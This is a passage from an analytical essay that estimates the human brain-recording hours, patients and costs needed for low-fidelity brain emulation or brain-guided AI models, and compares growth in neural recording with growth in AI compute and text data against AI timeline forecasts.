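Splitting an area's 26 hours among 13 people works only if their recordings can train one shared core, because each person's neurons are recorded for only two hours. That is at the low end of what Mineault and colleagues expect each neuron to need, and their estimate covers only visual areas in animals. Two hours is also a long time to record during an operation. At 20 minutes per patient, the project would need 9,360 patients.

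Surgeons also won't spread the electrodes evenly across brain areas. If they reach the least accessible area a tenth as often as the average one, the project would need 15,600 patients to get 26 hours of recording from that area. By then, the project would have an average of 260 hours per area, most of which it wouldn't need.

With long-term implants, the limit is the number of brain areas covered rather than the hours recorded. Someone who records for four hours a day provides 26 hours within a week, so 120 people with implants in three areas each could in principle cover all 360 areas in that time. But 1,000 people with implants only in the hand and speech areas would record 9,360 hours in less than three days and leave nearly all of the 360 areas unrecorded.

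### Why the total is closer to a floor than a forecast

The 26 hours is the amount of recording a model needs to predict 80 percent of the repeatable response to still pictures. That target makes sense in visual cortex, where the experimenter controls the input. An area involved in planning gets most of its input from other parts of the brain, so its activity can't be predicted from a picture in the same way. Nobody has measured how many hours of recording a model of such an area would need.

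The project would also record few neurons, which a count of hours doesn't show. If each probe recorded 100 neurons, 26 hours per area would yield 2,600 neuron-hours. Wang and colleagues used roughly 21,000 neuron-hours per area to train their shared core in mice. Matching that in people would take about eight times as many patients, and human areas are much larger than mouse areas and probably more complex.

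Interactions between areas are mostly missing too. The 360 areas form 64,620 pairs, and a patient with electrodes in three areas covers only three pairs. Even if no two patients covered the same pair, 1,560 patients would cover 4,680 pairs, or 7 percent. Covering every pair once would take at least 21,540 patients. A developer could skip some pairs, since many areas have no strong direct connection, but reasoning and conversation presumably depend on many areas working together.

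A two-hour recording also captures very little of the learning that takes place over days or weeks. Covering unfamiliar situations would add more hours. If each area needed 26 hours for each of ten kinds of task, the total would be 93,600 area-hours.

Glasser's map leaves out everything below the cortex, including the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* adds 54 subcortical regions to the map. At 26 hours per region, this would raise the total to 10,764 hours. The same study also uses other maps with between 90 and 463 regions, so the choice of map alone could put the total between 2,340 and about 12,000 hours.

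The total would be lower if matching areas in the left and right hemispheres could share a core, because there would then be only 180 areas to record. *Heritability and cross-species comparisons of human cortical functional organization asymmetry* notes that the borders in Glasser's map lie in roughly corresponding places in the two hemispheres. However, sharing a core would work badly for language, which depends more on the left hemisphere in most people. Mineault and colleagues also expect that choosing each stimulus based on the neurons' responses so far could greatly reduce the recording needed.

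A low estimate is 540 area-hours, based on 180 areas and the macaque V1 projection of 3 hours per area. A high estimate is about 390,000 area-hours. It assumes 414 regions at 26 hours each, and that the shared core must also improve from 0.7 to 0.8, which would take 36 times as much data according to the earlier fit. The true total could be higher still, since neither estimate includes interactions or learning.

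### A model of one person

Pooling helps with what brains have in common. In most people, the visual cortex detects edges and the motor cortex controls reaching, so a core trained on other people should need only a short calibration for each new person, as the shared core did for new mice.

No amount of data from other people can show what one woman remembers about her grandmother's kitchen. A general model could learn some values from other people's data, such as the dislike of cruelty that nearly everyone shares, but not whether this woman would lie to protect a friend.

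Recordings are also unlikely to reveal a memory that the person never recalls while the sensors are on. Someone who spends every session thinking about work may leave almost no trace of her childhood. The developer would therefore have to prompt memories, opinions and difficult choices one at a time:

personal hours = calibration + items × minutes per item × repeats ÷ 60

With 10,000 items at one minute each, repeated three times to reduce noise, the total is 500 hours, or about four months at four hours a day. Calibration would add only a few hours if the sensors could cover all the relevant areas at once. Nobody knows how many items a recognizable model of a person needs. 1,000 items would take 50 hours, and 100,000 would take 5,000 hours, or more than three years at the same pace.

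Recording everything a person knows is not feasible. Zheng and Meister estimated that a person could absorb at most about 30 billion bits in a century, and expressing that much at 10 bits per second would take another 95 years. People forget most of what they experience, so the real amount is far smaller, but the model would still have to infer most of it from a sample. This is more likely to work for opinions, which tend to be correlated, than for memories of particular events.

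Choosing a sensor is difficult too. Electrodes in three areas would miss most of a memory, while a scanner covers the whole brain but might not distinguish two similar memories. At the earlier prices, 500 hours of interviews with the person would cost $12,500, compared with $500,000 for 500 hours of fMRI. It would make sense to start with interviews and use the scanner only for things the person can't put into words.

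These 500 hours are in addition to the recordings for the general model. In the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to combine data from many individuals.

### An ordinary model guided by brain data

The smallest dataset is for a model that learns mainly from text and behavior, with brain recordings used only where those fall short. Suppose a developer scans 20 people for four hours on each of the six groups of abilities that Mineault, Griffiths and Escola consider hard to infer from behavior:

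6 abilities × 20 people × 4 hours = 480 hours

At $1,000 an hour, 480 hours of scans would cost $480,000. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola suggest a similar total of 500 hours, but both totals are guesses. Eight people at two hours each would give 96 hours, and 100 people at ten hours each would give 6,000.

Scanner hours and electrode hours measure different things, so the 480 hours can't be compared directly with the 9,360. A comparison in the same unit is possible if behavioral data removes the need to record from some areas:

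remaining area-hours = 9,360 × (1 − share that behavior covers)

If behavior covers 90 percent, 936 area-hours remain, which would take 156 surgical patients. At 99 percent, 94 area-hours remain, which would take 16 patients. The number could also be zero if extra behavioral data works as well as the recordings.

### Published totals

The table collects the three scenarios, with recording costs at the earlier example prices.

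| Scenario | Total | Range | Recording cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 9,360 area-hours | 540 to 390,000 | $7.5 million in operating-room time |
| One person, given a general model | 500 hours | 50 to 5,000 | $500,000 with fMRI |
| Guided model | 480 hours | 96 to 6,000 | $480,000 with fMRI |

The $1–2 billion in Rao's table for a human low-fidelity model is more than 100 times the cost of the operating-room time. The two figures cover different things, since the workshop's list of bottlenecks includes storage, computing, testing and the development of better recording technology. Its participants may also have had far more recording in mind. A million hours, the amount in Patrick Mineault's conversion, would cost $1 billion at the hourly price of an fMRI scanner. Rao gives no breakdown, so there is no way to check. The same report's mouse estimates also differ, with $20 million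 or more in the table and $5–10 million for mouse studies from the working group.

Most other published totals are for detailed emulation and include the cost of mapping the brain's wiring, which none of the three scenarios needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of this mapping separately.

| Estimate | What it covers | Mouse | Human |
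|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, low-fidelity | Recording, modeling and testing | $20 million or more | $1–2 billion |
| Rao, high-fidelity | Wiring, activity and running the model | | $2–4 billion |
| Asimov Press | Wiring of the first brain | Low hundreds of millions | About $100 billion |
| Asimov Press | First complete emulation | About $1 billion | Tens of billions |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Wiring scan | | $4 billion with light microscopes, $100 billion with electron microscopes |

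The cheaper scan relies on expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. The $4 billion estimate depends on engineers being able to combine the best existing preparation method with much faster optics that don't yet have the necessary resolution.

Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, which he describes as a simple extrapolation from the mouse at current equipment costs. He puts the entire human emulation at tens of billions of dollars, so the two estimates are consistent only if prices fall. He expects the emulation in the late 2040s, but says it could easily cost ten times more and arrive 20 to 50 years later.

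The cost of mapping the brain's wiring has been falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and Schons calculates that a $1 billion human connectome would require a price of one cent per neuron. Much of the recent progress comes from automating proofreading, the checking of traced neurons. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that human proofreading of one mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. Schons says a new Google tool cuts that work by a factor of about 80, which would lower the cost to roughly $90–260 million.

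Recording has no comparable shortcut, so cheaper wiring diagrams won't help a low-fidelity project much unless researchers learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure.

Besides recording the brain and mapping its wiring, detailed emulation would require researchers to find out how neurons change as they learn, perhaps by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining the results. The LessWrong post estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. For a low-fidelity model, researchers would try to infer these changes from recordings instead, which is one reason 26 hours per area is probably too few.

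The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schons helped write the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the LessWrong post relies mainly on that report.

### Is emulation worth the money?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that paying for emulation before the arrival of general AI is probably not a cost-effective way to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Its author made the estimates with extensive help from an AI model and calls them very simple. For an investment of $100 million, the calculation is

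0.3% × 1% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

The 0.3 percent is the chance that emulations arrive in time only because of the money. The author thinks $100 million would bring them forward by about a third of a month, which matters only if a global pause on AI development would have collapsed during that time. The 1 percent is the chance that there is such a pause and that emulations are useful. The 10 percentage points are the reduction in risk if everything works. By the same method, a $10 million program would do about five times better per dollar, and a $1 billion program about six times worse.

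The last two numbers are little more than guesses. If each were ten times too low, the investment would be 100 times more valuable. But the author has other reasons for doubt. Preparing and scanning a brain takes months even with unlimited AI help, so emulation would probably arrive at least a year after general AI. Each emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. A slightly wrong model of learning might also produce a mind that behaved as if it were on drugs.

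Much of this doesn't apply to low-fidelity emulation. The chips are mainly for holding the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory, and a low-fidelity model has no synapses to store. Work on one can also start before anyone slices up a brain. But the post's claim that we can already learn human values more cheaply from people and language models applies just as much to brain recordings.

One commenter on the post agrees that emulation is a poor investment. The main disagreement is in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, where one commenter mostly accepts the post's argument but makes an exception for wiring diagrams. He thinks human kindness depends on innate drives, which come from a few thousand small groups of neurons, and that researchers characterize only about ten of these groups a year. A wiring diagram could show them which groups to study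 first. The post's author replies that funders have a poor record of telling helpful projects from harmful ones, so a good argument for one project shouldn't outweigh the general suspicion.

The same commenter worries about low-fidelity emulations only if they can discover new things, because language models already reproduce what people know. If he is right, a low-fidelity model that can't discover anything is fairly safe, but it needs some other advantage over a language model to justify the cost of the recordings.

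### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the general-model scenario. The rows on core improvement all assume that the core has to improve from 0.7 to 0.8 after the first 26 hours per area, and they differ only in the slope. Mineault and colleagues fitted slopes of 0.15 for the core and 1.13 for the readout.

| Assumption changed | Surgical patients needed |
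|---|---|
| None | 1,560 |
| Left and right areas share a core | 780 |
| 54 subcortical regions added | 1,794 |
| 3 hours per area, as for macaque V1 | 180 |
| Core has to improve, slope of 1.13 | 2,500 |
| Core has to improve, slope of 0.15 | 56,000 |
| Ten kinds of task | 15,600 |
| 20 minutes of recording per patient | 9,360 |
| Least accessible area reached a tenth as often as average | 15,600 |

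The hours needed per area affect the total most, mainly because nobody knows how fast a shared core improves outside visual cortex. The number of tasks and access to rarely recorded areas come next, and the choice between 180, 360 and 414 areas makes little difference. Several of these changes can apply at once. With ten kinds of task and 20 minutes per patient, for example, the project would need 93,600 patients.

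## Comparing growth in neural data with growth in machine learning

These patient numbers assume today's recording technology. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once keeps rising, so a later project could collect more data from each subject. But AI developers are increasing their computing power and datasets much faster.

### How quickly recordings have grown

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record simultaneously had doubled about every seven years for five decades. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they collected 56 studies, beginning with single electrodes in the 1950s, and found that the logarithm of the number of neurons rose in roughly a straight line:

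log₂(neurons) = c + year ÷ T

T is the doubling time in years, and c sets the height of the line. The best fit for T was 7.4 ± 0.4 years. The pair also predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. At their rate, the number of neurons quadruples in about 15 years, so the forecast implies about 250 neurons in 2011. The largest electrode recordings now contain several thousand neurons. If 3,000 is typical of these, the doubling time since 2011 has been closer to 4.2 years.

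Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter too. Stevenson revised his own to six years, although his lab's web page of new records, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives seven. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2022), Urai, Doiron and colleagues added calcium imaging, which has grown faster, but didn't calculate its doubling time. Mineault and colleagues used a language model to find more papers, combined the results with the two older databases, and fitted a line to recordings made after 1990. They got doubling times of 5.2 ± 0.2 years for electrophysiology and 1.6 ± 0.2 years for imaging.

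The estimated doubling time also depends on the type of curve. An ordinary line through the logarithms treats growth from 2 to 4 neurons the same as growth from 1,000 to 2,000. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a blog post, instead gives more weight to large recordings, which are mostly recent, and estimates a doubling time of 4.5 years for electrodes. A curve that allows the growth rate to increase fitted better and put the doubling time in 2021 at 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

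| Estimate | Method | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording | Mostly electrodes | 7.4 years | 1.10 times | 49 years |
| Stevenson's update | Electrodes | 6 years | 1.12 times | 40 years |
| Mineault and colleagues | Electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.14 times | 34.5 years |
| xcorr, steady growth | Electrodes | 4.5 years | 1.17 times | 30 years |
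| xcorr, accelerating growth | Electrodes | 3.6 years | 1.21 times | 24 years |
| xcorr | Imaging | Just under 2 years | About 1.4 times | About 13 years |
| Mineault and colleagues | Imaging | 1.6 years | 1.54 times | 10.6 years |

The electrode estimates differ by much more than their stated margins, because those margins don't account for the choice of curve or starting date. The difference grows with time. The accelerating curve reaches a million neurons by 2045. Mineault and colleagues expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be commonplace in 2035, and another ten years of growth at their rate would bring that to about 38,000.

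### What the fits leave out

Each point on these curves is the number of neurons in one recording, regardless of its length. A ten-minute recording of a million neurons therefore counts for 1,000 times as much as a month-long continuous recording of 1,000 neurons, although the longer recording contains four times as many neuron-hours. The curves also leave out the number of subjects and what they were doing.

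Signal quality is missing as well. Mineault and colleagues say it is roughly constant in electrophysiology but varies widely in imaging, where out-of-focus light can blur the signal. A microscope can also cover more neurons by measuring each one less often. Zanichelli and colleagues accounted for sampling rates and estimated that the effective data bandwidth of neural recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. That is a doubling every 2.6 years over 17 years, slower than the 1.6 years for imaged neurons.

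The fitted line seems to follow typical recordings rather than the largest ones. Mineault and colleagues predict that imaging will reach 10 million neurons in 2035. Their growth rate implies about 85,000 neurons in 2024, when the record was already about a million.

Recording more neurons also doesn't improve every kind of model. Stevenson and Kording found that it didn't improve the predictions of models that treat each neuron separately. Models in which neurons influence each other did improve, but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so exponential growth in recording would improve them only linearly over time. If each doubling of neurons added 0.015 to OmniMouse's correlation, as each doubling of sessions did, the imaging trend would raise the correlation by about 0.01 a year, and the electrode trend by 0.003.

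### Growth in computing power and text

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six times, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that text datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, while PBS reported an estimate from the same institute of about 2.5.

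| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| Text datasets, higher estimate | 3.7 times | 6.4 months | 3.5 years |
| Text datasets, lower estimate | 2.5 times | 9 months | 5 years |
| Neurons per recording, imaging | 1.54 times | 1.6 years | 10.6 years |
| Neurons per recording, electrodes | 1.14 times | 5.2 years | 34.5 years |

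Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of only 1.49 a year since 2023, slightly slower than the number of imaged neurons. Compute has grown faster than neural recording largely because AI developers keep buying more chips, and neuroscience has had no comparable increase in funding.

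Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI notes that top AI companies have been expanding their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown, and that they can't keep doing so once they use a large share of it. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, it would still far outpace growth in neural recordings.

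Recent text datasets fit the lower growth estimate better. Epoch AI's figures rise from 370 billion words or tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. One later entry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is listed at 150 trillion, which would mean growth of 3.2 times a year. But that figure is far above every other entry, including the 23 trillion listed for a smaller model released with it.

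Text datasets can't keep growing at either rate. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for using the same text more than once. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. If datasets grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2027.

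Their 2022 estimate put the date for high-quality text at 2024. They moved it back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can train on the same text several times. The new date could move again, because the estimate leaves out private messages and AI-written text. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a large web archive, showing that web data grows roughly linearly. Once developers have used the existing stock, their supply of human text should therefore grow slowly.

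### When neural data could reach the size of a text corpus

The OmniMouse dataset has 150 billion neural tokens, a hundredth of the 15-trillion-token corpus assumed earlier. If every later dataset had the same number of sessions and hours, only growth in the number of neurons could close the gap:

years = log₂(100) × doubling time

The increase requires 6.64 doublings, which would take 10.6 years at the imaging rate, until about 2037. An electrode dataset that started at the same size would take 34.5 years, until about 2061.

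Hours and subjects can grow too, and the three growth rates multiply:

yearly growth in data = growth in neurons × growth in hours per subject × growth in subjects

The table combines hours and subjects into total recording time. Its dates count from mid-2026.

| Yearly growth in recording time | Imaging | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 years (2037) | 34.5 years (2061) |
| 20 percent | 7.5 years (2034) | 14.6 years (2041) |
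| 50 percent | 5.5 years (2032) | 8.5 years (2035) |
| 100 percent | 4.1 years (2030) | 5.6 years (2032) |

Extra recording time matters most for electrodes because the number of neurons per recording grows so slowly. If recording time grows by only 20 percent a year, the date for electrodes comes 20 years sooner. By the end of the fastest electrode scenario, laboratories would be recording almost 50 times as many hours as today. Recording each subject for longer could supply at most a sixfold increase, from four hours a day to 24, so nearly all of the rest would have to come from more subjects.

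If text datasets kept growing 2.5 times a year, neural data from imaging with a fixed recording time would never catch up. Matching the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of text would require a 2,000-fold increase in neural data, which would take about 18 years at the imaging growth rate and 57 years at the electrode growth rate.

### Why the imaging trend doesn't apply to people

For calcium imaging in animals, researchers usually genetically modify cells to produce a fluorescent indicator and replace part of the skull with a window. They don't do this to people to collect recordings, so a human project has to rely on electrodes, where growth has been much slower.

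Even that trend may be too optimistic for human recordings. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings that Mineault and colleagues found used multi-shank Neuropixels probes, which are not approved for human use. The trend combines data from different species, so human recordings can fall behind it when researchers use a new probe in animals years before they can use it in patients.

Growth in the number of neurons imaged in animals must also slow, because a brain has a fixed number of neurons. Researchers already record about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain at once, so the number recorded in that species can't double again. Growing from one million recorded neurons to the mouse brain's 70 million takes 6.1 doublings, or about ten years at imaging's growth rate. The trend would reach the whole mouse brain around the mid-2030s if nothing slowed it.

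Growth in the number of neurons recorded will probably slow, since brain tissue scatters light and makes deep neurons hard to image. Mineault and colleagues expect researchers to work more on signal quality than on neuron counts as they approach whole-brain coverage. They also conclude from simple extrapolation that recording every neuron won't be feasible in time to matter for AI safety. If the number of neurons recorded with electrodes keeps doubling every 5.2 years, going from 5,000 to the human brain's 86 billion would take about 125 years.

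### What could break the trend

A new sensor could suddenly increase the number of neurons recorded. A one-time tenfold jump in neurons per electrode recording would equal 17 years of growth at the current rate. Neuropixels probes dominate the largest recordings, which shows how much one device can contribute. Voltage imaging, which detects single spikes optically, has gone from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands since 2008, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. According to xcorr, optical methods also benefit from the huge markets for phone cameras and fiber optics, which make good light sensors cheap.

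Kording (2011) suggested in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that molecular biology might advance even faster than computing. With a molecular ticker tape, each neuron would record its own activity in a molecule, such as a strand of DNA, to be read later in a laboratory. No wire or beam of light would need to reach every cell. But reading the record would probably require removing the tissue, which would rule out most human uses.

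If many people bought implants, there would be more subjects and more hours of recording. Neuralink went from 21 users to somewhat more than 30 in ten months, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year. If both this and the electrode trend continued, its yearly data would increase a hundredfold in about eight years, but nearly all of it would still come from motor and speech areas. Consumer EEG headsets could add hours much faster because they need no surgery, but they can't pick out single cells, so they wouldn't change the trend in recorded neurons.

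A large public program is the most credible way to break the trend, at least in mice. The OmniMouse recordings took roughly 650 hours, so recording a hundred times as much would take 65,000 hours. Twenty microscopes, each running 2,000 hours a year, could do that in under two years with existing technology. At the prices given earlier, microscope time and surgery on 7,300 mice would cost $9–28 million, and staff would probably cost more than that. Mineault and colleagues expect concerted investment to matter most for electrophysiology, where the existing trend is slow. However, the BRAIN Initiative's budget is shrinking, which suggests that a large public program is becoming less likely.

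AI could speed up neuroscience by sorting spikes, labeling behavior and designing experiments. It could do less to shorten the weeks an animal needs to recover and learn a task, or the years a human implant spends in clinical trials. Faster research would also help AI developers, so neural data wouldn't necessarily gain on machine learning.

AI might help more by making better use of the recordings that already exist. Language-model researchers are working on the same problem because text is in short supply. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on small sets of text. They found that limited data hurt larger models more, which fits the finding that OmniMouse gained little from larger networks.

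They also trained models to predict the next word both from ordinary text and from text with some words hidden. This worked as well as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but required more computing. An equal gain on neural recordings would match two years of growth on the electrode trend or seven months on the imaging trend. But OmniMouse already hides parts of its input during training, so it may have much of this benefit.

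### How the dates compare with AI forecasts

People who want a human-like model as a safer route to advanced AI need the neural data before other developers build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, predicted "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

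The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later median dates for general AI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Those dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and the institute's definition requires it to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

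The most optimistic catch-up date in the table is 2030. Compared with the fast AI forecasts, that is more than two years after OpenAI's target but about two years before Metaculus's date for the first general AI system. Under the slow forecasts, every catch-up date in the table except 2061 comes before the AI dates. After catching up, researchers would need several more years to train and test a model. The 2024 workshop's estimates of seven and twenty years for a human model give 2031 and 2044, so its shorter estimate also falls after the earliest AI dates.

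A project that starts now can still be worthwhile if AI arrives late or if a small dataset turns out to be useful, but it has little chance of influencing AI systems built by 2028 if it needs recordings to grow a hundredfold first.

### Does neural data need to match text?

Matching a token count could give a model very little new information. If the OmniMouse mice watched the same films and the microscope recorded 100 times as many neurons, the dataset would reach 15 trillion tokens but cover the same 21 million moments, in more detail but with no new behavior.

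Neural data also can't add enough tokens to do much about the shortage of text. OmniMouse's tokens equal 0.05 percent of the estimated stock of 300 trillion text tokens. Text datasets are growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, so adding that many tokens to the stock would delay its exhaustion by about five hours. Villalobos and colleagues list other kinds of data among the possible solutions but note that scientific data in general has not yet proved useful for training language models.

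If recordings only supplement text and behavior, the project doesn't have to wait for any trend. One fMRI scanner running 2,000 hours a year could collect the 480 hours for the guided model in three months. The first brain samples are the most valuable, so a developer could learn a lot about whether brain data helps long before the dataset approached the size of a text corpus.

For a general model, the number of neurons per recording matters less than how many human brain areas and kinds of task the recordings cover. None of the doubling times above measures growth in that coverage, so they can't predict when a general model will be possible.
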